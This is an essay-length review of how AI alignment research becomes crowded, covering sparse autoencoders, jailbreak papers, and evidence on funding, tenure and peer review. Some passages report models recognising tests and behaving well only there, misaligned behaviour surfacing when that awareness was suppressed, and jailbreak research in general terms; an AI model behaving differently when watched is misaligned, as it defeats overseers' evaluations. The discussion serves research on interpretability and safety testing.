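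The instructions told participants not to worry if a project was slightly too long, and none of them had to carry it out or use it to get a job. A follow-up could ask the same people which project they would choose for their own fellowship. If they switched to the easier one, incentives would be a more likely explanation than poor judgement.

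## Sparse autoencoders and jailbreaks as two crowded topics

Paper counts and expert ratings show which topics are popular, but not how researchers came to work on them or how they found out whether the work was worth doing. Both are unusually well documented for sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting models, and jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Many newcomers took up each topic, and people who had worked on them later criticised them in public. Most topics don't get this scrutiny, so these two cases show how crowding can happen but not how common it is.

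### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts these numbers represent. They first studied one neuron at a time, but some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

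A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the few active features to build an approximation, x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. If the method works, each feature represents a concept a person can name, so a researcher can read the model's activity as a short list of these concepts.

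Anthropic popularized sparse autoencoders in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split 512 neurons of a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked mainly on the basic science of sparse autoencoders and on scaling them to larger models. Interpretability preprints increased about fivefold from 2023 to 2025, and by then dozens of people were working full-time on sparse coding, the research agenda that includes sparse autoencoders.

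### Why newcomers could start quickly

Training a sparse autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of computing power, but newcomers could skip that step because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can type a sentence and see which features activate. Someone with little computing power could therefore find a striking feature and show it to a mentor.

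Newcomers who preferred to improve the method also had a convenient way to measure progress. They could change the training procedure and check whether the new autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. If it did, they had a result to show, even if nobody could do anything new with the autoencoder.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

By early 2025 the DeepMind team wanted to know whether all this work was useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare features with, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the practical task of detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples.

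They expected the autoencoder to help most with unfamiliar requests. A probe that can use every activation might learn accidental patterns in its training examples, while one limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to. They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 requests to a Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the test requests contained jailbreaks of kinds not in the training set, and others looked dangerous but were harmless.

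The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe using only the single best feature could not fit even its training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

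Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations, x̂, to see whether the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The table shows how far these probes scored below probes trained on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training requests | New requests of familiar kinds | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

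The loss was at least 16 times as large on unfamiliar requests as on new requests of familiar kinds. A team that tested only familiar kinds of requests would have concluded that the autoencoder preserved nearly everything.

The autoencoder did help the team clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at telling the two groups of requests apart, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such clues probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed.

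The team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It still expected them to be useful in some situations, and recommended that future work investigate their limitations instead of trying to improve reconstruction scores.

### Comparisons with simple methods

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where they expected them to have an advantage, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of such methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets, a task for which DeepMind's team had found autoencoders helpful. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan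 and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The team's account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how a fashionable method can accumulate favourable results. Sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong, simple baseline. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A few months earlier they had published more positive findings, and a fellow with three months to produce a result might reasonably have stopped at those.

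Smith and colleagues also list disappointing results in removing knowledge from models, steering their behaviour and detecting deception. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, but Kantamneni's team showed that a better probe could remove this kind of advantage. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reported that autoencoders of different sizes captured different aspects of a model, which weakened the hope that they would all converge on one true list of the model's concepts.

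### What defenders thought the tests missed

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's experiment tested the wrong claim. He said that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a better classifier for unfamiliar requests, because good classification may not depend on using only a few concepts. Another participant in the discussion added that sparse autoencoders might find concepts nobody had thought to look for, because, unlike linear probes, they are trained without labelled examples of a concept.

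Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering such unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where nobody can collect data that separates good reasoning from bad. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what people want to hear may give identical answers in training. His team once used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and said that when a simple method does better, people should often lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole.

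Nanda replied that many results together had changed his mind, and that a really powerful tool should have had more convincing uses by then. He still valued sparse autoencoders for generating hypotheses. In one example, two MATS fellows found features that indicated whether a model recognised a person or thing. Altering these features made the model invent facts about unknown subjects or claim ignorance about familiar ones.

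### From complete explanations to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI. The team would judge each project by a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for the real goal. It admitted "significant tactical errors" in its earlier research. It had judged that work by reconstruction error and sparsity, which taught it little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether sparse autoencoders could make any activation interpretable.

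The team's main example came from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested by subtracting a pattern from its activations, and then found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They derived the best pattern from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

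Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to try simple methods first and, after about two weeks of open-ended exploration, to check whether their findings help with a proxy task. It often suggests that less experienced researchers start with a tentative task, because exploration requires more research taste. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people worked full-time in this style, less than a third as many as worked on reverse engineering. Even so, DeepMind's team found it hard to tell whether reverse engineering was overcrowded.

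One critic objected that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. The DeepMind team conceded that the biggest breakthroughs might come from undirected research, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they thought researchers' tastes and incentives already led them to do too much of it.

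The episode is only partly an example of streetlighting. Researchers were pursuing a very ambitious goal, a complete explanation of a neural network, but measured their progress with an easy score. Proxy tasks can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching models that openly admit to lying, yet still miss strategic deception.

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think. In Lindsey's account, interpretability has become more necessary even though complete explanations remain distant. Newer models can solve more problems without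 writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss warning signs. Investigators also need to know why Claude took unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems.

Some newer tools build on the autoencoder idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compress a model's activations into a written description, then reconstruct the activations from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods confirmed these findings.

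Newcomers also still work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a June fellowship project that extends them, and the write-up describes them as "a valuable tool". By October, another fellow was improving a newer Anthropic technique for reading concepts from a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Both projects extended methods that established researchers were already using, though two projects are too few to show a pattern.

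### A challenge to the original premise

A newer dispute is whether neurons needed untangling at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the standard example in 2019, a car feature that seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata now attributes this to ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published example.

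In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a modern model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons' responses have one main job and 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on how broadly a job is defined. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons are concisely describable and predictable, but Cammarata was also on that team.

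The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* shows that the argument has attracted attention outside the field. If Cammarata is right, many people spent about three years on a tool for a largely misdiagnosed problem. Newcomers had little reason to suspect this, because some of the most respected researchers in interpretability had made the diagnosis. Part of the change may also come from the models, since Cammarata found that later improvements in network design made deep layers much easier to read.

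### The cost of finding out

DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Other researchers took longer to respond. Arb Research's 2025 review still listed dozens of outputs on sparse coding, though some of these came before the negative results or were already under way when they appeared.

Established teams did most to popularise sparse autoencoders and lead people away from them, but newcomers contributed to both. Kantamneni and Engels were early in their careers at MIT when they published their criticism. Kantamneni later joined Anthropic, and Engels helped write Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Publishing a negative result evidently did not end their careers, though well-known co-authors may have helped the paper get noticed.

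Other newcomers had useful evidence much earlier. In the discussion that Marks joined, a researcher recalled that simple methods had worked surprisingly well for classifying and steering models' activity in a 2023 MATS project. The results appeared as a single figure in a larger paper, and the researcher regretted not publishing them separately. Another MATS fellow was working on sparse autoencoders at the time, but nobody compared the two approaches.

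Researchers had to build sparse autoencoders to find out whether they worked, so the early effort was not wasted. But they could have compared the method with linear probes sooner. Suppose a comparison takes five people three months, or 1.25 person-years. If 75 people are working on the method and an earlier result would have led a fifth of them to switch topics half a year sooner, it would have freed 7.5 person-years. The comparison would be worthwhile even if far fewer people switched, provided they had something better to work on.

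### Why another jailbreak may teach little

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, then a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, criticised a different kind of crowding, in jailbreak research. Rando treats jailbreaks as tests of the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. The earliest papers were valuable because they showed how easily this training failed. Some later ones found fundamentally new kinds of attack.

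Rando argues that academics then turned the subject into a contest like ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for better scores. A typical paper modifies a known attack and reports that it succeeds 5% more often. Rando points out that researchers still test models' robustness with an early attack rather than its slightly better successors. If specialists have little use for the improvements, the papers probably add little.

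Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. After the original paper on exploiting them, the influential work introduced fundamentally different attacks or defences, instead of hundreds of variations. He proposes three criteria for a jailbreak paper at a major conference:

- It should defeat a model or defence that people claim is robust, using requests that the model's policy actually forbids.
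- It should reveal a new weakness, not vary a known attack or get around the latest patch for one.
- It should explore new risks as models change, for example in systems that handle images or act as agents.

These criteria are hard for newcomers to follow. They may find nothing if they look for a new kind of weakness, but they can usually report a success rate if they vary a known attack. A supervisor who sees only the finished papers will find it hard to tell an unlucky search from a lack of effort, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

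### Replies to Rando

The version on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies from colleagues. In one, a colleague argues that researchers judge their own impact poorly and tend to believe their paper is the exception, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees but thinks essays like his still encourage people to reflect, and he recommends asking colleagues for their views before starting a project.

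Another reply is that incremental papers build a larger community, whose shared knowledge may eventually lead to a breakthrough. This resembles Alon's case for easy first projects. Rando largely accepts the reply but would prefer people to learn on problems where their work is more likely to make a difference.

Colleagues also pointed out that commercial systems had become harder to jailbreak. Rando attributes most of this progress to closed systems with many components, which protect users but are harder for outsiders to study. He noted that people had still broken every system in some way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the point, arguing that researchers had made slow progress even on simple problems before they turned to language models.

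Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of defences in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that over the previous decade researchers concentrated on improving target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, so many defences seemed to work until later tests exposed flaws. Their co-author Stephen Casper also commented on drafts of Rando's essay, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent.

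Automation has since further weakened the case for routine jailbreak papers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Hundreds of people have taken part in the programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic made the comparison on its biological safeguards. Where such tools work, another variation on a known attack will add little, but people may still be needed to recognise an unfamiliar kind of weakness.

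Rando noticed the crowding while he was still a junior researcher, within about two years of the first well-known attacks on chatbots. It is less clear whether anyone changed course. Red-teaming was still a busy subject in Arb Research's 2025 review, but that category includes work Rando would welcome. No one seems to have counted how many routine jailbreak papers came from students and how many from established groups. Sorting a few hundred jailbreak papers by Rando's criteria and by the first author's career stage would show whether newcomers write more of the routine ones.

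## Evidence from changes in funding, tenure and peer review

The histories of sparse autoencoders and jailbreaks can't show whether the same researchers would have chosen other problems under different rewards. Testing this requires comparing researchers whose funding, job security or reviewers changed with similar researchers whose circumstances stayed the same. Some studies do this through natural experiments, which use changes nobody made for research purposes to compare otherwise similar people or groups. In a few cases, researchers have assigned people to different conditions at random.

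### Funding the scientist for longer

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life-science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints scientists and lets them decide what to study. The NIH mostly pays for projects that applicants describe in advance.

| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH grant |
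|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | Whatever the scientist chooses to study | The project in the application |
| Length of a term | Five years | Three to five years |
| First review | Lenient | The same as any other |
| After an unsuccessful review | Two more years of declining support | Funding ends |

HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled the investigators', then compared how much each group changed after the appointments. If, for example, the investigators went from four highly cited papers to nine and the prizewinners from four to six, the estimated effect would be three papers, because the prizewinners' gain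 of two suggests how much the investigators would have gained without the appointment.

HHMI appointments were associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The share of papers reaching the top 1% therefore rose by about 40%, so higher output alone does not explain the increase in top papers. The investigators also produced more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, and they moved further from their previous topics. We would expect these results if they were taking more risks.

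The main weakness of this evidence is that HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. HHMI also provides more money and prestige than an ordinary grant, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the long terms, the freedom or the tolerance of early failure. That tolerance is limited to the early period, and the demanding reviews that follow may be why HHMI investigators kept working hard, although in theory forgiving failure weakens the incentive to do so.

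Funding a person also lets them mix risky and safe projects. The sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote the study of chemical links with Foster, recommends funding people for this reason in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). In the earlier example of grant renewal, a risky project had a 20% chance of success and a safe one had a 90% chance. Someone with only the risky project has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. If they also run a safe project, that chance falls to 8%.

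### What scientists say they would study

Fast Grants, an emergency programme, began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020. Scientists could apply in under half an hour, and the first decisions took 48 hours. Its founders later asked recipients what they would do if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and reported the answers in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who replied, 78% said they would change their research "a lot", 81% said it would become more ambitious, and 62% said they would work outside their usual field. Only 44% said they would test more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

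The last figure is low compared with the others. Many of these scientists apparently thought work could be ambitious without their colleagues expecting it to fail. They may have been thinking of larger experiments or longer projects, which a funder could support without taking a risk on strange ideas.

The survey had no comparison group. Eighty-one recipients replied, from a programme that made more than 260 grants, and people who have just received quick, flexible money have reason to approve of it. They were also predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions can be unreliable. In answer to another question, 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, but the programme's founders thought most would quite possibly have found the money elsewhere eventually.

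Every recipient also ran a laboratory or research programme, because the rules required it. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* is more useful for junior researchers' views, because it gathered comments from researchers at different career stages in several countries. In 18 of them, researchers described fitting ideas, topics or methods to what would probably win funding. A junior natural scientist in Switzerland said that the first question anyone asks when writing a proposal is "What is the right strategy to get the grant?" Others described writing large proposals to raise income and using a small part of it for the research they cared about. If this is common, a list of funded projects is a poor guide to what scientists are working on, and an even poorer guide to what they think matters.

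### The price of changing topic

Some funders try to attract scientists to neglected subjects by setting aside money for work on those subjects. The NIH does this through requests for applications, which invite proposals on a topic it has chosen. Scientists can respond to a request or propose something else through the ordinary application process. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these choices to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction.

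For each scientist and each request, the economist Kyle Myers measured how similar the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts was to that of the request. His slides for a summer course, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, set out the model in its simplest form:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected number of competitors

Here σ measures how much a closer match between a request and a scientist's work attracts applicants, and φ measures how much money does. If a request is less similar to someone's work by ΔS, the money must rise by σΔS/φ to keep that person equally likely to apply. The last term accounts for the rivals that more money attracts, who put other applicants off. Without it, scientists would look less interested in money than they are.

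Getting scientists to change direction was expensive. In an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a small shift, and the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine developer who switches from one virus to another but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. Myers's slides give an elasticity of about 0.1, which means 10% more expected money changes the similarity of the work by about 1%.

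Scientists responded to money, but much more to familiarity. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request for applications had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers reported in his 2024 slides that the changes in research direction lasted. The American Council on Science and Health, summarising the earlier version, wrote that many scientists returned to their old interests when the grant ended, but the slides are the better source because they are later and Myers's own. According to the published abstract, targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because they attracted more productive scientists.

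The requests were not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on the model being roughly right about why people apply. The estimates measure what it costs to persuade a scientist to switch topics, but not whether the new topic is worth the effort. The scientists studied already had equipment, staff and a reputation in one area.

Redirecting newcomers should take less money, although they too are affected by the loss of impact that Hill and colleagues found among people who change subject. If redirections last, a modest sum that influences someone's first topic may achieve more than a large grant to the same person ten years later. Funders would then have good reason to care about which projects they offer beginners, and favouring the wrong ones would do more lasting damage.

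Grant size can matter too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of US academic researchers how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length chosen at random, would change their research. In slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they report that larger grants led people to expand existing projects, while smaller grants led them to start new ones. A funder who wants professors to try a neglected problem might therefore do better with several small grants than with one big one.

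### Before and after tenure

Universities offer tenure partly so that scholars can take risks without losing their jobs. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before their promotion to tenure until five years after it. Nearly all of them were promoted between 2012 and 2015.

The number of papers rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. It then stayed high in laboratory subjects but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding keep laboratories productive. Very few people stopped publishing, so there is little support here for the fear that secure academics stop working.

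The timing is good evidence that the job contract affects output. People who received tenure six years after their doctorate showed the same pattern as people who received it after fourteen, so age can't explain it. Tripodi and colleagues found no such break among graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not received tenure. Academics' publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and spread out again afterwards, which would make sense if candidates were all working towards a similar standard.

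After tenure, papers were more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways but less likely to be among the most cited 5% in their subfield. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, about a third dropped one, and nearly all kept at least one old topic. Papers on new topics did better than post-tenure papers on old topics, but neither did as well as the same people's pre-tenure papers on the old topics. That last comparison covers only the roughly 5,000 people who took up a new topic.

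Novelty rose without a sharp break at tenure, so the evidence that researchers put off risks until they have a secure job is weaker than the evidence on output. People may instead grow more adventurous as they gain experience. Tripodi and colleagues say they have not shown that tenure causes the change.

Part of the decline in highly cited papers may also come from how universities choose whom to promote. They promote people who have recently done well, and some of those people were lucky. Suppose every academic has a 10% chance each year of writing a major paper, and universities promote only those who have written one in the past five years. Every promoted academic will have had a success in the five years before tenure, but only 41% will have one in the five years after, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Real promotion rules are less strict, so the effect would be smaller. The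 sample also leaves out people who were refused tenure, who might have included some of the boldest researchers.

Job security may come too late to free scientists to work on harder problems. They usually get tenure many years into a career, when their skills, staff and reputation are all tied to a particular subject. Jessica Calarco, a sociologist quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Do academics publish less after getting tenured?*, thinks the pressure to earn tenure leaves many researchers burnt out by the time they get it.

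### After a leading scientist dies

A newcomer might also avoid a problem because someone powerful already dominates it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. An early death usually has nothing to do with how promising a subfield is, so this is one of the cleaner natural experiments on scientific careers.

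After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield, while everyone else published about 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders apparently had good ideas for these subfields but had stayed away until then.

Why outsiders had stayed away is less clear. Few of the scientists who died had been able to block rivals directly, for example by sitting on the committees that award grants. Outsiders may have expected to lose arguments with a famous expert, or thought the important questions were already being handled well. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the surviving collaborators formed a close group or had influence over journals and funding, so an approach can stay dominant after its founder dies.

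The study doesn't show that eminent scientists are bad for their fields, because it can't include the discoveries those scientists would have made if they had lived. It also defines outsiders as people who hadn't written papers with the star, so they could be either postdocs or senior people from a neighbouring subject.

Alignment has a few prominent mentors who each train many people, and some of their former fellows may hesitate to challenge them. But leaders can also make room for new approaches without leaving the field. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, it made it more acceptable for newcomers to try something else. A junior researcher with the same results would have found it harder to convince people.

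### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Researchers willing to take risks still have to persuade the people who judge their proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition for medical research grants. They hid the applicants' names and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined medical subjects that earlier papers had not combined.

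Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers also scored proposals lower when they were close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. The finding about expertise is firmer because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. The experiment also didn't track how the projects turned out.

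If alignment reviewers behave the same way, interpretability researchers would be the toughest judges of interpretability proposals. That would tend to reduce crowding, unless reviewers were even harsher on untried ideas.

Talking to other reviewers may add to the caution. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) asked 369 reviewers to score 97 projects in two grant competitions. Each reviewer then saw randomly varied scores attributed to other people and could revise their own. Reviewers reduced their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

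A small example shows why this hurts unusual ideas most. Suppose two reviewers both give a conventional project 6 out of 10, but give an unusual one 9 and 3, so both projects average 6. The reviewers then see each other's scores. The one who gave the unusual project 9 lowers it to 8, while the one who gave it 3 raises it only to 3.5. Its average falls to 5.75, and it loses to the conventional project, which stays at 6.

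Because the experimenters controlled which scores people saw, this is strong evidence that bad scores influence people more than good ones. But the two competitions together awarded only a little over $250,000, and reading someone's score differs from discussing a project with them. The more negative reviewer may also have been right.

Peer review may favour safer projects than individual reviewers would choose. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals with different sets of review scores. When the average scores were the same, the researchers tended to favour the proposal on which reviewers disagreed. The researchers who rated AI safety proposals for Baig and colleagues likewise leaned towards newer and harder projects. Neither group had to defend a failed grant, and reviewers can disagree about a proposal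 because it is badly written, not only because it is bold. Still, if researchers like these are willing to take risks, some of the caution in peer review may come from averaging their scores.

Funders can change that rule cheaply. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer advance a project even if the others disagree. Fast Grants similarly looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, though at least three people reviewed each successful application.

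### Juniors and grants of less than a year

Most of these people ran laboratories or had tenure, and there is direct evidence that junior researchers respond differently. In the survey by Myers and Tham, a longer grant made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks. They infer that job security and a long grant are each worth more when combined. An untenured researcher who spends a five-year grant on an idea that fails has to apply for a job with no results to show, whereas a tenured professor still has one.

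This fits the HHMI result, since most of those investigators had established careers before their long appointments began. It also suggests that giving alignment fellows more time would not be enough to produce bolder projects. Fellows might also need to know that an honest failure would not end their funding. These answers came from a survey about hypothetical grants, and Myers thinks funders would have to change real grants to find out whether people behave as they say (Nature, 2024).

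Longer grants may still help juniors by making them feel less hurried. Longer grants and larger grants each reduced researchers' focus on speed, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. A fellow who felt less hurried might not choose a riskier problem, but could spend another month checking whether a simple baseline did as well as their own method.

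Gaps between grants also hurt junior researchers most directly. *Science, Interrupted* examines NIH laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. Over the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut monthly spending by an average of more than 20%, and by more than 90% at the worst point. Most of the cut came from payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants had some protection. The head of a laboratory usually has a university post to fall back on, but a postdoc or technician may have to leave.

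An independent alignment researcher on a short grant has neither the university post nor the other grants. None of these studies covers grants as short as those in alignment, which often last less than a year. Even the less generous scheme in the HHMI comparison usually funded people for at least three years. The effect probably has the same direction for shorter grants, but nobody can extrapolate its size at six months from results at three and five years.

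Short grants do leave researchers less time to get results before they have to apply for more funding. Suppose a researcher needs a month to write up results and apply for the next grant, and the funder takes two months to decide. The results then have to be ready after three months on a six-month grant and after nine months on a one-year grant, so doubling the grant's length triples the time in which a difficult idea can start to work.

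A funder with a fixed budget can support as many people at any moment with one-year grants as with six-month grants, but if it never renews grants, the longer ones halve the number of new people it can take on each year. That is a real loss in a field where it is still unclear who is good at the work. The loss is much smaller for a funder that already renews most of its six-month grants, because most of its researchers get the full year anyway, although they don't know they will when they choose their problem.

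## How alignment programmes and funders try to build research judgement

Most alignment programmes have only a few months with each newcomer, so they cannot offer anything like tenure or a five-year appointment. They can influence who judges newcomers, which projects newcomers can join and what they learn about choosing problems. Employers limit what this achieves, because even a fellow with excellent judgement needs a job. In late 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what kind of people they needed.

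### What employers look for

Technical organisations strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. They mainly lacked senior researchers with time to supervise. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spare looked for people who needed little guidance. MATS concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive.

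Employers therefore want people who will carry out someone else's plans but could also make their own. A newcomer who only carries out plans gets little practice at making them. MATS thinks training people to set new research agendas may do more for the field than adding staff to existing ones.

Most technical organisations interviewed expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. Organisations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors, because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

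MATS chose the organisations itself and describes the results as impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS had not specifically checked. The interviews are therefore better evidence of whom employers want now than of whom they will hire in a few years.

### Depending on one mentor

MATS reports that employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Papers may therefore matter most for getting into a fellowship, and a mentor's opinion for getting a job afterwards. By Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning, this should encourage some risk-taking, because a mentor can vouch for a fellow's effort.

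But mentorship also gives the fellow a strong reason to please one person. The same mentor may propose the project, supervise it, endorse the extension and write the reference. A fellow who decides in the third week that the project is unimportant could lose the endorsement and a good reference by saying so.

*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) describes a similar problem among doctoral students who bend their interests to suit their adviser. The resulting ideas are compromises, and the students miss a chance to develop taste. Olah suggests that they either move to a group that shares their interests or temporarily adopt their current group's interests and try to choose good problems within them. Changing groups is hard during a three-month fellowship.

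Mentors differ in what they look for in a fellow. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has supervised many newcomers, gives the rough weights he uses to judge collaborators.

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Carrying out ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Making good day-to-day decisions about direction | 10% |
| Choosing important research directions | 10% |
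| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other qualities, such as teamwork | 5% |

If a mentor applied these weights literally, an extra point for speed would count four and a half times as much as one for choosing important directions. This makes sense for Perez, since he often sets the direction for junior collaborators himself, and he limits the weights to his own kind of experimental research. But an overall recommendation based on them would be weak evidence of whether someone can choose a problem.

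A second reference from a mentor with different interests would reduce this dependence. It would also fit evidence from other sciences, where successful students usually worked on topics or knew things that their main mentor did not.

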